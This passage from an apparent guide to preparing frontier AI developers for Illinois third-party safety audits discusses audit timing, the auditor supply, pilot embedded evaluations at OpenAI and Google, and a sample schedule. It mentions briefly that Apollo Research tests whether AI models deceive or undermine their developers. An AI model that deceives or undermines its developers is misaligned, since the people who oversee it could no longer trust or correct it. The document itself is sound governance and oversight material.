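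Researchers have also found financial benefits from repairing controls. Hollis Ashbaugh-Skaife and colleagues reported in 2009 that a company's cost of raising money from shareholders fell after an auditor confirmed that it had repaired its controls. Changes in controls moved that cost by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. Weili Ge and colleagues studied small companies exempt from the auditor's opinion, and estimated in 2017 that the exemption had saved them $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014. Over the same period, companies that failed to disclose and repair weak controls lost about $719 million in earnings.

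Some of the research is unfavorable. In a 2010 paper in the *Journal of Finance*, Peter Iliev compared companies just above and just below the size at which section 404 first applied. Companies on either side of the line are much alike, so the comparison comes close to an experiment. He found that the rules led companies to report earnings more cautiously but reduced the market value of small companies overall. Sarah Rice and David Weber (2012) found that only a minority of companies that had to correct their accounts because of weak controls had admitted the weakness beforehand.

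On balance, the evidence favors audits in which an outsider tests controls and somebody with power reads the result. In the Illinois audit, an outsider tests controls, and somebody with power may read the result. But Illinois lacks a useful rule from the Digital Services Act, which requires a platform to respond to its auditor's recommendations within a month and either carry them out or explain why it will not. Illinois auditors must make recommendations on compliance, but developers do not have to answer them. A developer that wants its audit to have an effect could publish an answer anyway.

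None of this proves that audits will prevent an AI catastrophe. Researchers can count how often companies correct their financial accounts, but catastrophes are too rare to compare audited developers with unaudited ones. Researchers will have to use indirect measures, such as how many tests finish late or how long an intrusion goes unnoticed, and they can track these only if companies record them the same way each year. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly notes that outside evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

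### The first Illinois cycle

The Illinois General Assembly wrote that a large developer must "annually retain" an auditor, but it set no date by which the auditor must finish. The 30-day period for publication starts when the developer receives the report, so a slow audit delays publication.

Suppose a developer signs a contract on 15 January 2028 for an audit of that calendar year. The auditor finishes testing in February 2029 and delivers the report on 15 March, and the public sees a redacted copy by 14 April, 33 months after Governor Pritzker signed the Act. The developer could argue that it had retained its auditor on time. The Attorney General could answer that the auditor had not completed the audit in 2028, and the penalty clause applies to a failure to have an audit performed.

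An audit period from 1 January to 30 September 2028 would avoid most of these problems. The auditor could report by mid-December, with nine months of operation and three of the summaries on internal use to examine. The next audit would cover the period from 1 October, so every month would be audited.

The first audit could also extend back into 2027, because several of the duties in Section 10 apply a year before the framework does. The text neither requires nor forbids an auditor to examine that year. A developer should specify in the contract whether the audit covers 2027, and assume that someone will eventually check its 2027 system cards against the evidence.

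#### Companies that have just become large

The 90-day rule gives a growing company very little time to prepare. If its revenue first passes $500 million in 2027, its framework is due on 1 January 2028 and its audit duty begins on 31 March.

A company's managers will see from the monthly accounts that it is approaching the threshold, but perhaps not long in advance. A company that passes $500 million in October has about three months before it must have a framework and six before it must retain an auditor. That is enough time to write the rules and find an audit firm, but the controls will have barely started to run.

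Developers can become subject to the audit duty in two other ways that leave even less time. The revenue test includes affiliates, so a small laboratory that a large corporation buys on 10 June 2028 could become a large frontier developer that day, with an audit duty from 8 September. The Act does not specify whether the buyer's revenue from before the purchase counts, but a careful lawyer would assume it does. A rich company that has never trained a frontier model also qualifies as soon as it starts training one. If it starts on 1 March 2028, it must have a framework that day and an auditor by 30 May, but it can prepare beforehand because it chooses the starting date.

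Latham & Watkins advises developers below the thresholds to track their growth and start preparing early. The easiest protection is to begin keeping evaluation and incident records when revenue reaches, say, half the threshold, because those are the records a company cannot recreate.

### Who could do the audits

When Illinois lawmakers passed the bill, MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimated that the AI safety community had about a year and a half to build the expertise needed. About six months of that have passed. Latham & Watkins expects the rules on competence and independence to shrink the pool of eligible auditors considerably at first, and suggests looking at firms that audit cybersecurity or other algorithms.

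The audits would require relatively few people. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive or undermine their developers, is sending six people to work inside OpenAI for four months, a total of 24 person-months. If each Illinois audit took as much work and ten developers needed one, the total would be 240 person-months, or 20 people working full time for a year. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because Apollo is studying one kind of risk, not compliance.

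The mix of skills is the harder problem. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who has audited AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because it can't audit a role it doesn't understand. He also thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents, since a million documents can be as useless as none. A developer should therefore reserve its engineers' time for interviews as well as set up a data room.

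Money and politics further limit the choice of auditor. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting on AI verification, describes outside evaluators as short of resources and poorly informed about how companies develop their models. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have criticized some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much AI safety work. An accounting firm would avoid that criticism, but it would need specialists, and many of the best work for the evaluators those critics target.

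#### The White House deadline

Demand for auditors will rise a year before the Illinois duty begins. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with a White House task force to hire external auditors, set up an internal safety monitoring team and produce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the month. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company aims to have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

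*Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) notes that the accord is nonbinding, and Stan points out that it sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. Four weeks is very little time to choose an auditor. A company that signs with the first available firm may find that the firm fails the Illinois test of financial independence, or has helped design the controls it would have to judge. It would be sensible to apply the Illinois rules when choosing an auditor this year.

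The accord will probably increase the supply of auditors, because the firms hired this month will learn the work on voluntary audits in 2027. But the six companies could also keep most of the experienced people busy, leaving a developer outside the accord with few candidates in 2028.

### What the pilots have tested

By early December 2026, no developer had published a full compliance audit of the Illinois kind. Several had let outsiders try parts of one.

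METR's pilot at four developers in early 2026 came closest in breadth. METR published the result on 19 May, nine weeks after the end of the month it assessed. That interval is a useful guide for planning a trial audit, though a less skilled team or one working with less cooperative companies could take longer.

In another pilot, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in August inside sealed hardware, which kept each side's secrets from the other (MINT Research, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026). Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions. Sealed tests can therefore work on a commercial model as well as on a laboratory prototype, though this was one of Google's smaller models. AVERI, a nonprofit that former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026),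 will not fill the gap in the supply of auditors itself. Brundage wrote in *The Launch of AVERI* that it was "not trying to be the auditors exactly" and wanted to get the first pilots started.

OpenAI's program goes deeper into one company. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, the company named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors. Its protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, and Illinois requires no cooling-off period. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of its six weeks on site from early December:

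- Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides the equipment.
- OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on each request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
- Transluce controls the text of its report. OpenAI can request redactions of nonpublic information, and Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally.
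- A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full findings.

An Illinois auditor could copy the public list of requests and refusals with almost no effort, but could not accept the ban on publishing results about internal models, because the law covers internal use.

Critics think the access is too narrow. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to act voluntarily, but thinks Altman has not met his pledge.

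Apollo Research and OpenAI then disagreed about the scope of their agreement. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had described work on training, evaluations and internal deployment. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by 5 December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, was complaining on social media that OpenAI had reduced the scope to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterization. Whoever is right, a dispute over scope three weeks after the announcement could take up much of a four-month project. A contract for a trial audit should name the models, teams and months it covers.

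Auditors who work inside a company may also come to share its view. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that placing auditors alongside staff was likely to cause this "cultural capture". Limiting an annual audit to a few weeks on site and changing the team every few years would reduce that risk.

### An example schedule

The hypothetical schedule below is for a developer that already has a framework under California's law but few written controls. It runs for 13 months, from December 2026 to December 2027.

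| Months | Main work | Ready to move on when |
|---|---|---|
| December to February (3) | Design the controls: commitment register, evaluation and decision files, incident and deviation logs, archive | Every promise has an owner, and the release system blocks a dummy release |
| March to August (6) | Run the controls and keep the evidence | Staff have completed two internal-use summaries, at least one real release and one incident drill |
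| September and October (2) | Trial audit by an outside firm | The firm has delivered written findings, each with a grade |
| November and December (2) | Repair what failed and run it again; publish the final framework; agree on the auditor's contract | No serious finding remains open |

The incident log has to work within weeks, before the design phase ends, because Illinois and New York both require incident reports from 1 January 2027. Its first version can be a shared document and a telephone list.

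Levi and colleagues suggest a trial audit to find problems before audits become compulsory. Two months is enough for a narrow trial, covering perhaps one model and ten controls. Brundage and colleagues estimated that an audit that samples logs and repeats evaluations would take several months, so the company should limit the trial to the controls whose failure would matter most. Some of the rules the auditing firm will examine already apply in 2027, so the trial may uncover actual breaches of them. Cooley warns that audit reports can become roadmaps for regulators, which is a reason to fix faults quickly, because having a written finding that nobody acted on is worse than having no written finding.

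#### What can overlap

The search for an auditor can begin in the first week and continue alongside the other work. An outside firm can review the design of the controls in April or May, while they are running, which leaves the autumn for testing how they worked. Staff should make repairs as problems appear rather than saving them all for November. If they find in April that a weekly check misses contractors, the check's owner should fix it that week.

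Repairing a control restarts the count of its runs, because evidence from before the change is then of little use to an auditor. A weekly control redesigned at the end of August will have run about nine times by the end of October. A quarterly control repaired in November has time for one more run at most. The company should therefore finish the controls that run least often first, even though the frequent ones are usually easier.

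#### What slips first

Design is likely to be the first phase to run late because senior people must settle arguments they have avoided. A framework may contain dozens of phrases as open to dispute as OpenAI's "large-scale internal deployment". If design takes five months instead of three, and the company keeps the six-month run and the trial audit, it will have no time for repairs before January.

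Managers will then want to shorten the time the controls run, since nobody outside the company will notice. It would be better to start the undisputed controls on 1 March and add the others later, each with its own starting date. The trial audit is usually disrupted next, either because developers all want the same few firms in the same autumn or because the engineers are busy with a model release. Booking the firm by February and naming a deputy for each engineer it needs to interview would reduce both risks.

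A company that starts in June 2027 could still design controls for evaluations, releases and incidents in six weeks, run them for four months and use the last six weeks for a small trial. Its controls in other areas would be untested at the start of 2028, and it should tell its auditor which ones. Illinois sets no passing score, so the company could recover from an honest first report with several deviations, but it may not be able to recover records missing from 2027.

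#### Work worth doing under any law

Most of the schedule would still apply if Congress replaced the Illinois audit before it begins. Congress may do so, and a developer could reasonably hesitate to spend millions of dollars on the audit for that reason. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, any federal substitute has to require outside audits of how the developer assesses catastrophic risk and how it reports critical safety incidents. Evaluation records, decision files and incident files are useful for both. The commitment register is useful even if no audit ever takes place, because California already requires developers to follow their published frameworks and New York will from January.

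The work specific to Illinois can wait until the second half of 2027. It includes the procedure for redacting the audit report, the format of the summaries for auditors and the final terms of the audit contract. A developer can reserve an auditor earlier and include a clause that ends the contract, or converts it to a federal audit, if the law changes. The developer should not postpone the six months of running the controls, because even if Congress changes the audit requirement late in 2027, an auditor may still ask for that year's records.
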